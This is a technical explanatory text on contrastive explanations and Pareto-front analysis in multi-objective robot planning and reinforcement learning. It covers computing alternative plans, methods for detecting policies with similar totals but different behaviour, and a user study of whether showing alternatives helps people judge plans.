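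A comparison also shortens the answer, because it can leave out every reason that applies equally to both options. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, studied programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. One fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If the user asks why the program fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, it is enough to say that the program had its own card and preferred to use that one.

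The questions Krarup and colleagues collected were about which actions the plan contained, when they happened and in what order. Someone who asks "why the detour?" may be thinking of time or something else, and the question doesn't show which. Sukkerd and colleagues avoid guessing by making one comparison for each objective.

### A model that keeps the meanings

Sukkerd and colleagues have the designer record features such as distances and obstacle densities so that the planner can describe a plan in terms of minutes and collisions. A function QAᵢ(s, a) calculates from these features how much action a in state s adds to objective i.

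The designer also supplies words for each objective and assigns it to one of three kinds, which determine how the explanation reports it:

| Kind of objective | Example | Report for the detour in Building 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | 0.1 expected collisions |
| Standard measurement | Travel time | 15 minutes |
| Graded severity | Intrusiveness | Very intrusive in no areas |

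The planner finds its policy π in the usual way, by minimising the weighted total. It then calculates the expected total of each objective separately:

Jᵢ(s) = QAᵢ(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · Jᵢ(s′), summed over all next states s′

This is the Bellman equation without the search for the best action, since the policy has already fixed the action. It takes little extra work and provides the first part of the explanation, what the user can expect from the chosen plan. Sukkerd and colleagues generated verbal explanations from a model of this kind in their 2018 workshop paper. The 2020 paper added the full method for computing alternatives.

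A designer has to write these descriptions for every new application. In slides from 2021, Garlan suggests the approach would also suit scheduling an outpatient clinic, where the objectives could include patients' waiting times and physicians' overtime. The general method would stay the same, but the designer would need new features, functions and vocabulary. If the designer leaves out an objective, such as how often patients see the same physician, the explanation can't mention it. A patient could then read that a schedule is the best possible on every objective, even though it is poor on the one they care about most.

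### Finding a plan that does better

To find an alternative that improves objective i, the planner solves a modified version of the original problem:

1. It sets a limit θᵢ on the objective, which is the chosen plan's value minus a required improvement δᵢ.
2. It reduces the objective's weight to a small positive number and leaves the other weights unchanged.
3. It finds the policy with the lowest new weighted total among those that meet the limit.

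The limit guarantees the improvement, so the weights are needed only to select the plan that gives up least on the other objectives. The reduced weight must stay positive because positive weights ensure that the result is Pareto-optimal, as in ordinary planning. This still holds with the limit, since any policy at least as good as the result on every objective would also meet the limit.

In Building 1, suppose the planner wants to improve on the detour's 15 minutes. With the weight of time close to zero, only collisions and privacy matter. They cost 1 for the detour, 1 + 3 = 4 for the corridor at half speed and 6 + 3 = 9 for the corridor at full speed. The result depends on how large a saving the planner requires:

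| Required saving | Plans that meet the limit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | Half speed, full speed | Half speed |
| More than 1 and up to 5 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| More than 5 minutes | None | None |

The planner then fills in a sentence template. If it requires the alternative to save any time at all, the user reads something like "I could arrive 1 minute sooner by taking the corridor at half speed instead. However, this would take me through a private area. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the intrusion." If it requires a saving of five minutes, the user reads that taking the corridor at full speed would save five minutes but add 0.5 expected collisions and go through a private area. Both plans are also drawn on a map, so the text doesn't have to describe the routes in detail.

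The searches for fewer collisions and fewer private areas find nothing, because no plan has fewer than 0.1 expected collisions and the detour already crosses no private areas. This tells the recipient that the detour is the best plan for both. Privacy still conflicts with time in Building 1, and it is at its best value because the robot gave up time for it. Sukkerd and colleagues describe this case as one in which an objective does not conflict with any other, which is not quite right here.

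In Building 2, the search for a faster plan also fails, so the recipient learns that the detour is best on all three objectives. The two buildings therefore get different explanations, even though they have the same policy and value function.

One alternative can improve several objectives at once. If the robot had chosen the corridor at full speed, the search for fewer collisions and the search for fewer private areas would both return the detour. The explanation would then be that the detour avoids 0.5 expected collisions and a private area but takes five minutes longer.

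A simpler method would be to raise the weight of time and solve the original problem again, but this can miss some alternatives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example with two objectives, where higher scores are better. Three of the options score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.3). All three are Pareto-optimal, but no weights make the third one best. It beats the second only if the first objective has more than about 57% of the weight, and it beats the first only if that objective has less than about 46%. A planner can find the third option by setting a limit instead, requiring at least 0.6 on the first objective and maximising the second.

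### The optimisation problem

The planner can't test every policy in a large building, so Sukkerd and colleagues express the search as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some unknowns have to be whole numbers. The main unknowns are again the expected visits x(s, a). Each pair of a state and an action also has a switch Δ(s, a), which is either 0 or 1. The program minimises

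Σ x(s, a) · C⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a), summed over all states and actions

where C⁽ⁱ⁾ is the cost with the reduced weight for objective i. The conditions are:

- At every state except the start and the goals, the robot leaves as often as it arrives.
- At the start, it leaves once more than it arrives.
- Its expected arrivals at the goals add up to one.
- No action has a negative number of visits.
- At most one switch in each state is on.
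- An action whose switch is off has no visits. The program enforces this with x(s, a) ≤ X · Δ(s, a), where X is a number at least as large as any x(s, a) the program might need.
- The expected total of objective i is at most θᵢ.

Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, picture the visits as a flow through pipes. One unit enters at the start, and all of it must drain out at the goals. An action with an uncertain result is like a pipe that splits the flow in fixed proportions.

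For Building 1, let d, c, h and f be the expected visits to the detour, the entrance to the corridor, half speed and full speed. The flow conditions and a time limit of 14 minutes are:

d + c = 1

h + f = c

d + h + f = 1

15d + 14h + 10f ≤ 14

With the switches, the only solutions are half speed (c = h = 1) and full speed (c = f = 1). Half speed has the lower cost, 4 versus 9, so it is the alternative.

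Without the switches, the program could also return a policy that chooses at random. The best solution would then be to take the detour four times out of five and the corridor at full speed otherwise, which takes 14 minutes on average and has an average cost of only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. The recipient would read about a 14-minute delivery with an expected 0.2 collisions and 0.2 private areas, but every delivery would take either 15 minutes or 10. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude such policies because a robot carries out a delivery only once and deterministic policies are simpler to describe.

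Sukkerd and colleagues adapt their program from one by Dolgov and Durfee (2005). *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* introduced a way to find the best deterministic policy where earlier methods could find only randomised ones. Sukkerd and colleagues also give a version for robots whose tasks never end, such as patrolling a building. This version uses averages per step instead of totals and has a second set of unknowns for the states that the robot passes through only at the beginning.

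### Practical difficulties

In Building 1, the number X can be 1 because the robot never returns to a state it has left. X is harder to choose in a building with loops. If it is too small, it can rule out the best alternative, and if it is far too large, it can cause rounding errors that let the program use two actions in the same state.

Sukkerd and colleagues write that Dolgov and Durfee's approach computes X efficiently by finding the largest number of visits any policy could make. Schmalz and Trevizan show that this can fail without discounting. If a robot can drive back and forth between two rooms before going to the goal, there is no largest number of visits. Schmalz and Trevizan prove a bound that always works, but it is often too large to be useful. If the smallest transition probability is 0.2 and there are ten states besides the goal, the bound is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million.

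Another proposed solution is to start with a guess for X and keep multiplying it by a constant until the program finds a policy. This never stops if no such policy exists, which is the case whenever an objective is already at its best value. An explanation program would therefore have to check first whether any improvement is possible. It can do this by minimising the objective alone, which is an ordinary planning problem. Alternatively, many solvers have a built-in condition that allows only one variable in a group to be above zero, which makes both X and the switches unnecessary.

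The search can also take a long time. Finding the cheapest deterministic policy that meets a time limit is NP-complete, like the search for conflicts, so no known method is fast on every large problem. With three objectives, the planner may have to solve three such problems after it has found its plan. Schmalz and Trevizan reduce the work with a search that examines only the more promising states.

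An approximate answer may be good enough. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies for a broad class of costs. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required precision. An explanation based on such a policy could slightly exaggerate what the user would have to give up, since another policy might save the same amount of time with slightly fewer collisions. This would hardly matter for most deliveries.

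### How much better should the alternative be?

The required improvement can decide whether the explanation helps. Suppose a recipient would pay $1 to save a minute, $4 to avoid a collision and $2 to avoid a private area. The plans then cost them:

- Detour: 15 + 0.4 + 0 = $15.40
- Corridor at half speed: 14 + 0.4 + 2 = $16.40
- Corridor at full speed: 10 + 2.4 + 2 = $14.40

If the planner requires only a small saving, the explanation includes the half-speed corridor. For the recipient, that plan is a dollar worse than the detour, so they would wrongly conclude that the detour is best. If the planner requires a saving of five minutes, the recipient sees the full-speed corridor and correctly concludes that it would suit them better than the detour.

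Always requiring a large saving doesn't solve the problem. For the recipient from the first section, who counted a private area as equal to only half a minute, half speed was the best plan (15.5, against 16 for the detour and 16.5 for full speed). If the explanation included only the full-speed corridor, they would wrongly approve the detour. If both recipients saw both alternatives, they would judge correctly, but the method produces at most one alternative for each objective.

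Sukkerd and colleagues recognise that requiring only a small improvement can produce an alternative too similar to the original plan to show the tradeoff well. A large improvement may be impossible. If the planner required six minutes in Building 1, it would find no alternative and might report that the detour was already the fastest plan.

To avoid this, they turn the limit into a soft one. The alternative may miss the target, but the program adds a penalty for each unit by which it does so. Suppose the planner asks for a saving of two minutes, and the penalty is p for each missing minute. The costs are then:

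| Plan | Collisions and privacy | Minutes short of target | Total, p = 2 | Total, p = 4 | Total, p = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Half speed | 4 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Full speed | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With a penalty of 4 the program returns half speed, and with a penalty of 6 it returns full speed. With a penalty of 2 it returns the detour, the plan it was supposed to improve on, because the formula excludes only plans that take longer than that one. So the designer has to tune the penalty as well as the target. Sukkerd and colleagues also allow penalties that grow faster for larger misses, but they leave the choice of target and penalty to application-specific work. They suggest that the target could come from the user's question.

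### Letting the user choose the comparison

The designer's priorities determine which alternative appears, even though the comparison is meant to help people with different priorities. A user's question can also correct for this. Suppose Building 1 had a fourth route, through a loading bay, that takes 14 minutes with 0.5 expected collisions and no private area. Under the designer's weights, its collisions add a penalty of 5, while collisions and privacy together add 4 for the half-speed corridor, so a planner looking for any time saving would still choose the corridor. For an office worker who would pay $1 to save a minute, $1 to avoid a collision and $10 to avoid a private area, the loading bay would cost $14.50 and the detour $15.10, but the planner would never show them the loading bay.

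*Interactive Explanation for Planning-Based Systems* (Zhao and Sukkerd, 2019) proposes letting users ask "why" and "why not" questions about specific behaviour. Garlan's slides describe how this could work. The program turns the question into a constraint, finds the best plan that satisfies it and explains the consequences. The office worker could ask why the robot doesn't use the loading bay and learn that going that way would save a minute but add 0.4 expected collisions.

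Some questions concern the order of events, for example why the robot doesn't wait until somebody moves an obstacle out of its way. The program treats such a question as a request, writes it as a formula in temporal logic, and converts the formula into a small automaton that tracks whether the robot is still waiting, has satisfied the request or has broken it. The program then adds this information to each state of the original model and solves the resulting larger MDP for a policy that satisfies the request. If no policy can follow a sequence of states the user asked for, the program looks for one that follows as much of it as possible. More general requests are listed in the slides as future work.

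Users often need to ask more than one question. If the recipient in Building 1 asks why the robot doesn't use the corridor, the answer will describe the best plan that does, which takes the corridor at half speed and saves only a minute. The recipient would then have to ask whether the robot could go faster. Krarup and colleagues built a system that handles such follow-up questions in planning without uncertainty. Each question adds a constraint, and users can return to any earlier plan and continue from there. They stop when they accept a plan or decide that more questions would not help, perhaps because they prefer a plan of their own.

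Krarup and colleagues also consider what an explanation should contain if the user's suggestion is better than the planner's. This can't happen in Building 1, because the planner has found the lowest weighted total. But planners for large problems often stop before they find the best plan, so the user's plan may be better. The program should then report that the user's plan appears better and explain why. When the plans differ on competing objectives, it should describe the differences without presenting either plan as superior.

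Users still have to phrase their questions in terms the planner can represent. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner use the same names for actions, objects and facts, though the user's beliefs about how long an action takes or what it does may differ from the planner's model. A user could ask about taking the corridor at full speed, but not about sending the robot at lunchtime, when the offices are empty, unless the designer had included the time of day in the model.

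There is some evidence that people dislike comparisons with options they did not have in mind. Winikoff tested explanations for a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with 104 participants in the final analysis. Participants preferred comparisons to full explanations in two of six scenarios and preferred full explanations in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the comparison explained why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it. Winikoff suspects that participants had not expected the robot to throw the pancake. The comparison also left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which they may have wanted to know. He recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

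An unexpected alternative is the most useful kind for the recipient in Building 1, however, because they don't know that the robot could arrive five minutes earlier. It would make sense for the planner to present its own alternatives before taking questions. The recipient could learn from the first comparison that the corridor is an option, then ask about full speed.

### What "not worth it" means

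The last sentence of the template gives the planner's reason for rejecting the alternative. For the corridor at full speed, "not worth it" means that the five minutes saved have a weighted value of 5, while the added collisions and the private area have a weighted penalty of 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8. The sentence would be the same if the designer had set the weight of a collision to 100.

From the rejected half-speed corridor, the user can again infer only that a private area counts for at least as much as a minute. Sukkerd and colleagues also include each objective's contribution to the total cost in the explanation, which lets the user calculate some of the weights. The detour's 0.1 expected collisions contribute 1 to the total, so the weight of a collision must be 10. But the detour crosses no private areas, so privacy contributes 0 and the user can't calculate its weight, even though the robot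 took the extra minute for the sake of privacy.

Even a user who knew all the weights would not know why the designer chose them. An office worker might ask why avoiding a private area is worth three minutes, and the planner could answer only that the designer set the weight to 3.

Sukkerd and colleagues do not try to justify the weights. They consider some mismatch with users' preferences inevitable, because preferences change and methods for learning them have limits. They want users to decide whether a plan fits their own priorities, which requires only the gains and losses in the first two sentences, not the last sentence. For example, the recipient who would pay $1 a minute can read that full speed saves five minutes, adds 0.5 expected collisions and crosses a private area, and decide that this is worth it after all.

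Having the people affected choose the weights together gives the weights some justification. Garlan's slides include a system in which each person compares the objectives in pairs. If someone considers travel time eight times as important as safety and eight times as important as intrusiveness, and the other two equally important, the system converts this into weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the same person said that safety was twice as important as intrusiveness, their answers would be inconsistent, because travel time would then have to be 16 times as important as intrusiveness, not eight. When people disagree, the system suggests who could change which comparison to reach an agreement. A planner with weights from this process could tell the office worker who had agreed to them, but this would do little to reassure the worker if nobody from the private area had taken part.

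## Are objective totals enough for choosing among several policies?

A planner can avoid fixing the weights by returning every Pareto-optimal policy with its value vector and leaving the choice to the user. These policies form the Pareto set, and their value vectors form the Pareto front. In Building 1, the user would get all three plans: (15, 0.1, 0) for the detour, (14, 0.1, 1) for the corridor at half speed, and (10, 0.6, 1) for the corridor at full speed.

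This exposes conflicts that a weighted total hides. The recipient can see that the fastest plan has the most expected collisions and that only the slowest plan avoids the private area. In Building 2, the planner would return only the detour, so the recipient would know no compromise was needed. The recipients in the previous section whose best plan was missing from the explanation would also find that plan in the full set.

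In larger problems, a program usually approximates the set by solving the problem under many different weights and discarding every policy that another one beats. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) tried 1,000 combinations of weights for a simulated car on a motorway and got 12 policies. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* that even a small change in the weights can lead to a qualitatively different optimal policy.

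### Averages without their spread

A value vector contains expected totals, so it doesn't show how much the outcome varies. Suppose Building 1 had a lift that gets the robot to the recipient in 8 minutes half of the time and in 20 minutes otherwise, with 0.1 expected collisions and no private area. Its value vector is (14, 0.1, 0), which beats the detour's (15, 0.1, 0), so the planner would drop the detour from the set. If the detour always takes 15 minutes, a recipient who has to leave in 16 would prefer it, because the robot would arrive too late half of the time with the lift, but they could no longer choose it.

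*Distributional multiobjective decision making* addresses this by comparing policies by the whole distribution of their outcomes. The resulting set contains policies that are optimal for some users but missing from the Pareto front, and a smaller version of the set covers every risk-averse user. Ropke (2026) accordingly describes the Pareto front as capturing efficient trade-offs "for certain decision-makers". The drawback is that users get a longer list of policies and have to compare distributions instead of three numbers.

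### Similar totals, opposite routes

Even a user who is content with averages can miss important differences in how policies behave. Mone and colleagues show this by modifying a standard test problem in which a submarine looks for treasure on a grid. The submarine has two objectives, to find a valuable treasure and to reach it quickly. Their version has treasures to the left and right of the starting point. The two policies with the closest value vectors (their expected totals on each objective) go in opposite directions. The next two policies along the Pareto front behave most alike, although their vectors are much less similar.

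If the left half of the map were hostile territory, a naval officer would need to know which way each policy goes, but the front shows only treasure and time. Similarly, suppose Building 1 had a second detour that passed a reading room and had the value vector (15.2, 0.09, 0). The recipient would see two plans with nearly identical values and might pick the one that disturbs everyone in the reading room.

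Mone and colleagues call the general problem objective-behaviour misalignment. They treat each policy as a point in two spaces, one for its value vector and one for a numerical summary of its behaviour. Their formal condition for misalignment has two parts. Some policy must be among the k nearest neighbours of another in one space but not in the other, and the ratio

ρ(i, j) = distance between the behaviours of i and j / distance between their value vectors

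must vary widely among neighbours on the front. If the ratio were the same for every pair, a user could tell from the value vectors how differently two policies behave. The definition doesn't set a threshold for how much variation is too much.

### From recorded runs to flagged pairs

To find misaligned policies, Mone and colleagues use three steps:

1. They record 50 runs of each policy in the Pareto set and calculate its value vector.
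2. A neural network, the encoder, turns each run into three numbers. Averaging these over the 50 runs gives one point per policy.
3. A program compares neighbours in the two spaces and flags pairs with similar values but different behaviour, which a person then inspects on video.

The encoder receives the states and actions of each run but not the rewards. During training, it processes every run twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and learns to give the two versions similar numbers and other runs different ones. Nobody has to specify beforehand which aspects of behaviour matter. However, the resulting distances have no unit, and averaging over a policy's runs can hide variation among them. A policy that sends the submarine left in half of its runs and right in the others could end up near one that always sends it straight down.

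Two measures summarise how well the neighbourhoods match. Continuity penalises policies that are close in value but far apart in behaviour:

C(k) = 1 − 2 / (N · k · (2N − 3k − 1)) · Σ (rank of j by behaviour, as seen from i, − k)

Here N is the number of policies, and the sum covers every pair in which j is one of i's k nearest neighbours by value but not by behaviour. Trustworthiness swaps the two spaces, so it penalises policies that behave alike but have very different values. Both measures are 1 if the neighbourhoods match perfectly.

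As an example, take four submarine policies, and suppose for simplicity that both their values and their behaviours lie on a line. A and C go left, and B and D go right:

| Policy | Position by value | Position by behaviour | Nearest by value | Rank of that neighbour by behaviour | Penalty for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 | A | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | D | 3 | 2 |
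| D | 4 | 11 | C | 2 | 1 |

The penalties add up to 6, so continuity is 1 − (2 / 16) × 6 = 0.25. Trustworthiness is also 0.25. Low continuity is more worrying for somebody choosing from a front, because it means two plans with nearly the same totals may do quite different things.

Because both measures use only ranks, Mone and colleagues also plot the actual distances between consecutive policies on the front. A pair in the upper left of the plot differs little in value but a lot in behaviour, so it is a candidate for inspection.

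### Results on grids and simulated robots

Mone and colleagues first checked the encoder against a summary they had designed by hand, which counts a submarine's moves to the right minus those to the left, and its moves down. They used the left-right map and a "smooth" one, where the treasures lie along a curve and going further always brings a better treasure. They then applied the method to two simulated robots, a runner with 80 policies and a one-legged hopper with 160. All these results use k = 2:

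| Task | Summary of behaviour | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right map | By hand | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left-right map | Learned | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth map | By hand | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smooth map | Learned | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Runner | Learned | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper | Learned | 0.945 | 0.951 |

On both maps, the learned summary leads to the same conclusion as the hand-designed one. The robots' high scores are averages over many policies, so value vectors can still be a poor guide to how particular policies behave. Among the hopper's flagged pairs, one policy makes aggressive jumps and often loses its balance, while its neighbour on the front makes smaller movements and stays steadier. In another pair, one policy lunges forward and the other keeps its torso upright. These differences would matter to anyone who had to stand near the robot, but its objectives cover only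 forward progress, jump height and the effort of moving.

Mone and colleagues could hardly see a difference between the two runner policies they selected. The distances between the runner's behaviours were also small, at most about 0.3. On the smooth map, where all neighbouring distances should have been equal, the encoder produced values from 0.2 to 0.55, so small differences may come from the encoder. The evidence that the method detects obvious differences, like the hopper's, is therefore better than the evidence that it detects subtle ones.

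A difference that is easy to see may not matter to anyone. Mone and colleagues stress that their method finds candidates for inspection, and that deciding whether a difference is harmful requires information about the people affected. For example, lunging might be unacceptable in a hospital but irrelevant in an empty warehouse.

If a model is small enough to calculate expected visits, one could compare behaviours without an encoder. Zhang and colleagues do this for a small group of K policies by averaging their visits at each time step and measuring how far each policy departs from the average. Their measure, the objective conflict coefficient, is 0 if all K policies visit the same states and take the same actions, and K − 1 if they have nothing in common at some step. They use it to predict how hard it is to learn good policies for different weights. But it measures differences in behaviour,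 so it would be high for two submarines that go in opposite directions to collect nearly the same treasure, even though choosing between them involves hardly any compromise.

### Grouping the policies

Finding the odd pairs still leaves the user with the full list of policies. Before Mone and colleagues, Osika and colleagues divided the set into a few groups of policies that were similar in both value and behaviour. They represented each policy's behaviour by its five most important states, selected with HIGHLIGHTS, the method for summarising a single policy. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for good groupings and returned several, because a grouping may separate the policies well by value but poorly by behaviour.

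In the motorway example, the car's objectives are to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. All 12 policies avoid collisions well, so the choice is between speed and keeping to the right. Osika and colleagues grouped the policies once by value and once by behaviour, and in most cases the two groupings agreed little better than chance. The recordings showed differences that the totals did not, such as whether a car slows down to change lanes and how much distance it keeps.

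Osika and colleagues suggest showing users without technical training one representative policy from each group. This would make the choice easier, but it could hide the same differences again. For example, one group contains three fast policies with similar totals. Two overtake flexibly, while the third stays well behind the car in front. The three remain together even when the grouping weighs both value and behaviour, so a passenger who saw only one representative might never learn that a fast but more cautious car was available.

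The algorithm's advantage over a standard clustering method also varied by problem. It scored 2.45 against 1.75 for the quality and variety of its groupings in a spacecraft-landing problem, but the two methods were nearly equal in a mining problem (2.61 against 2.62) and close in the other two. The newer, encoder-based method applies more widely than HIGHLIGHTS because it requires only recorded runs, whereas HIGHLIGHTS requires action values.

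### Which behaviour produces which total?

A user may also want to know what a robot does to save energy or gain speed. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) study this by removing one type of behaviour from an agent's training data and observing how its totals change. They record 25 runs of an expert agent for each set of weights, cut the runs into stretches of 20 steps and group similar stretches. They then train one new policy on all the data and others on the data with one group left out each time.

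For the simulated runner, with equal weights on speed and energy saving, the totals were:

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In the recordings, group 0 is made up of short, slow hops, and the other two groups of longer, faster strides. The results for groups 0 and 2 make sense, since removing the slow hops made the robot faster and less economical, and removing the strides in group 2 had the opposite effect. (One passage in the paper's discussion reverses the result for group 0.) But removing the fast strides in group 1 also made the robot faster, which the recordings don't explain.

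Some of the effects are no larger than the error in the method. The policy trained on all the data is supposed to imitate the expert, but for a simulated swimmer with a high weight on saving energy, it scored 36% higher on speed than the expert. Removing any one group changed its speed score by at most 28%. In other cases, removing a group made both objectives worse, as with a group of fast diagonal movements for a four-legged robot that should travel both east and north. This is evidence of harmony, because such movements help with both objectives, but a policy may also do worse because it has less data to learn from.

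If the attribution is sound, the user can learn from it something the totals don't show, for example that the economical policy saves energy by taking short hops. That could help someone choosing a robot for a crowded corridor.

### Correlations and key decisions

Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, try to make a large set understandable by describing its overall patterns. They computed 215 plans under different weights for a robot on a map of 69 locations, with the familiar objectives of time, collisions and intrusiveness. Statistical methods then produced three kinds of output:

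- Correlations between the weights and the results. A high weight on intrusiveness went with longer trips and more collisions.
- Groups of similar plans. There were four, which Wohlrab and colleagues named fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant.
- Decision trees, which show how the weights affect an important choice. At one location, the robot goes on to a public area if intrusiveness has a high weight and collisions a low one. With other weights, it may enter a private area or avoid the location altogether.

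The decision trees show where a small change in the weights changes a decision. In a second example, a fleet of drones looks for targets while trying not to be shot down. At one point in the mission, the fleet descends by two levels if the weight on avoiding destruction is below 0.82, stays at the same altitude if the weight is between 0.82 and 0.91, and climbs if it is higher. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would not change this decision, but raising it further to 0.83 would.

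Correlations are riskier to rely on because they describe the set of plans as a whole. In Building 1, the correlation between minutes and expected collisions over the three plans is −0.98, so a summary based on it would describe faster plans as less safe. The recipient who only slightly minds a private area would then be less likely to choose the corridor at half speed, even though it is faster than the detour and no less safe.

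The summaries also leave users with many variables to consider. The method for actions and other categories cut the number from 35 to 25 for the robot (29%) and from 80 to 35 for the drones (56%). The method for purely numerical data cut it by less than 10% in both cases. The plots captured between 56% and 78% of the variation among the plans. Grouping the plans reduces the reading further, but Wohlrab and colleagues acknowledge that untrained users may find the plots difficult. They intend the approach mainly for training people before they set weights.

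None of these four methods is supported by evidence from end-users. Mone and colleagues, Osika and colleagues, and Rajapakse and colleagues watched the recordings themselves, and Wohlrab and colleagues interpreted their own plots. Osika and colleagues call user studies a critical next step and propose giving people the same policies with and without information about behaviour, to see which leads to better decisions. There is also no agreed way to compare such methods. Rosero's *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* lists suitable benchmarks and quality measures among the field's open questions.

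### Why not add another objective?

A designer could reply that value vectors are enough if they contain everything that matters. If the submarine must stay out of the left half of the map, the designer should count its moves there as a separate objective. If people in a reading room mind the robot, the planner should count the reading rooms it passes. The front would then show the difference without an encoder or videos.

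This is the right repair once somebody has identified the concern and can measure it. It can even recover plans that comparing behaviours would never find. Suppose the detour in Building 2 passes a reading room and the corridor does not. The planner returns only the detour, so there is no second policy to compare it with. With reading rooms as a fourth objective, the value vectors become:

- Detour: (15, 0.1, 0, 1)
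- Corridor at half speed: (17, 0.1, 0, 0)
- Corridor at full speed: (16, 0.3, 0, 0)

Now all three plans are Pareto-optimal, and the recipient can spare the readers by waiting one or two minutes longer.

But the designer has to think of the reading room first. Mone and colleagues argue that designers rarely know every relevant objective in advance, and that watching two policies with similar totals can reveal an objective they had overlooked. They expect designers to then revise the objectives and solve the problem again. Some concerns are also hard to quantify. A designer can easily count moves to the left, but it is much less clear how to score whether a hopping robot moves smoothly enough for the people around it.

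Each new objective can also make the list of policies longer, as in Building 2, where one plan became three. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) uses eight objectives in a job-hiring problem and obtains more than 30 policies from each training run. Its figures highlight ten, including the best policy for each objective and a varied selection of others. An employer could compare ten policies on eight objectives, though not easily, and the policy that suited them best might be among the 20 or more that aren't highlighted.

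## Do people judge plans better when they are shown the alternatives?

People judged plans much better when they were shown the alternatives in the one experiment that tested this directly. Sukkerd and colleagues ran that experiment to evaluate their own explanations. Other experiments tested whether explanations help people find a good compromise or work out what an agent values. The results are more mixed, and some of these experiments measured only how well participants thought they understood.

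### Is this the best plan for you?

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant imagined sending a robot across a building with a package. Participants received a list of prices for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, so the experimenters knew which plan was best for each of them. Participants then saw the robot's proposed route on a map, said whether it was the best available at their prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

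Each of the 16 price lists came with three maps, making 48 different questions. Every map had the same corridors, but the obstacles and private areas were in random places. In half the questions, the robot's route was the best one at the participant's prices. In the other half, the robot had planned with different, randomly chosen priorities, and the correct answer was that a better route existed.

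All participants saw the route and its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw one to three alternative routes, each better on one objective, with a description of what the user would gain and lose. To check that people understood the task, the experimenters asked everyone to calculate what the robot's plan would cost them and added one deliberately easy question. They excluded seven people who failed these checks, which left 49 people without alternatives and 50 with them. Together, the two groups gave 297 answers.

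The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high when people were shown the alternatives, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues write that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but this confuses odds with probabilities. Someone who is right 68% of the time can't become 3.8 times more likely to be right, because the probability would exceed 100%.

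We can get approximate probabilities from the coefficients of their statistical model:

log-odds of a correct answer = 0.75 + 1.34 (with alternatives) − 1.01 (if the plan did not fit the prices)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For someone without alternatives whose plan did not fit, the log-odds are 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, which gives a probability of 44%. The percentages below are a calculation for this text, not figures from the paper, and apply to a typical participant and a question of typical difficulty:

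| | Plan fitted the prices | Plan did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Without alternatives | 68% | 44% |
| With alternatives | 89% | 75% |

The model assumes that showing people the alternatives multiplies the odds by the same factor in both columns. Sukkerd and colleagues checked this assumption and found no significant departure from it.

Participants who misjudged an unsuitable plan had approved it, so the first row means that people without alternatives approved 68% of the plans that suited them and 56% of those that didn't. They could hardly distinguish the two, even though they were shown each plan's time, collisions and intrusiveness. With alternatives, people approved 89% of the suitable plans and only 25% of the unsuitable ones. The true effect could be much smaller or larger. At the lower end of the confidence interval, alternatives would raise the share of unsuitable plans that people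 correctly reject from 44% to about 61%, and at the upper end to about 85%.

Participants' confidence also didn't reflect when they were likely to be wrong. Without alternatives, it averaged about 2.8 out of 4 whether or not the plan suited them. Seeing alternatives raised it by 0.42 points in both cases. Sukkerd and colleagues combined correctness and confidence into one score, counting confidence as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. For unsuitable plans, they estimated from their model that this score was about −0.2 without alternatives and 1.5 with them. A user who isn't shown alternatives may therefore accept the wrong plan and see no reason to ask for more information.

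### Understanding or arithmetic?

Every group in the experiment saw more than a raw policy and a single total value. Even the group without alternatives saw the plan's value vector, so the experiment measured how much alternatives add to that vector. People shown only a policy and a total would probably have done no better than the group without alternatives, but nobody has tested this.

The group shown alternatives could also have found the right answer without understanding much. The recipient in Building 1, for example, would pay $1 to save a minute, $4 to avoid a collision and $2 to avoid a private area. Once they read what taking the corridor at full speed would save and add, they only have to compare $5 with $4 to see that the detour is not their best plan. They don't need to know why the robot chose the detour, or whether time and privacy would conflict on another route.

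Without alternatives, the same person would have to notice the corridor on the map, estimate its time and collisions, and do the same sum. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people not having to search for alternatives themselves. The experimenters could have tested whether people also learned something about the tradeoff by then asking them about a new route without showing any alternatives.

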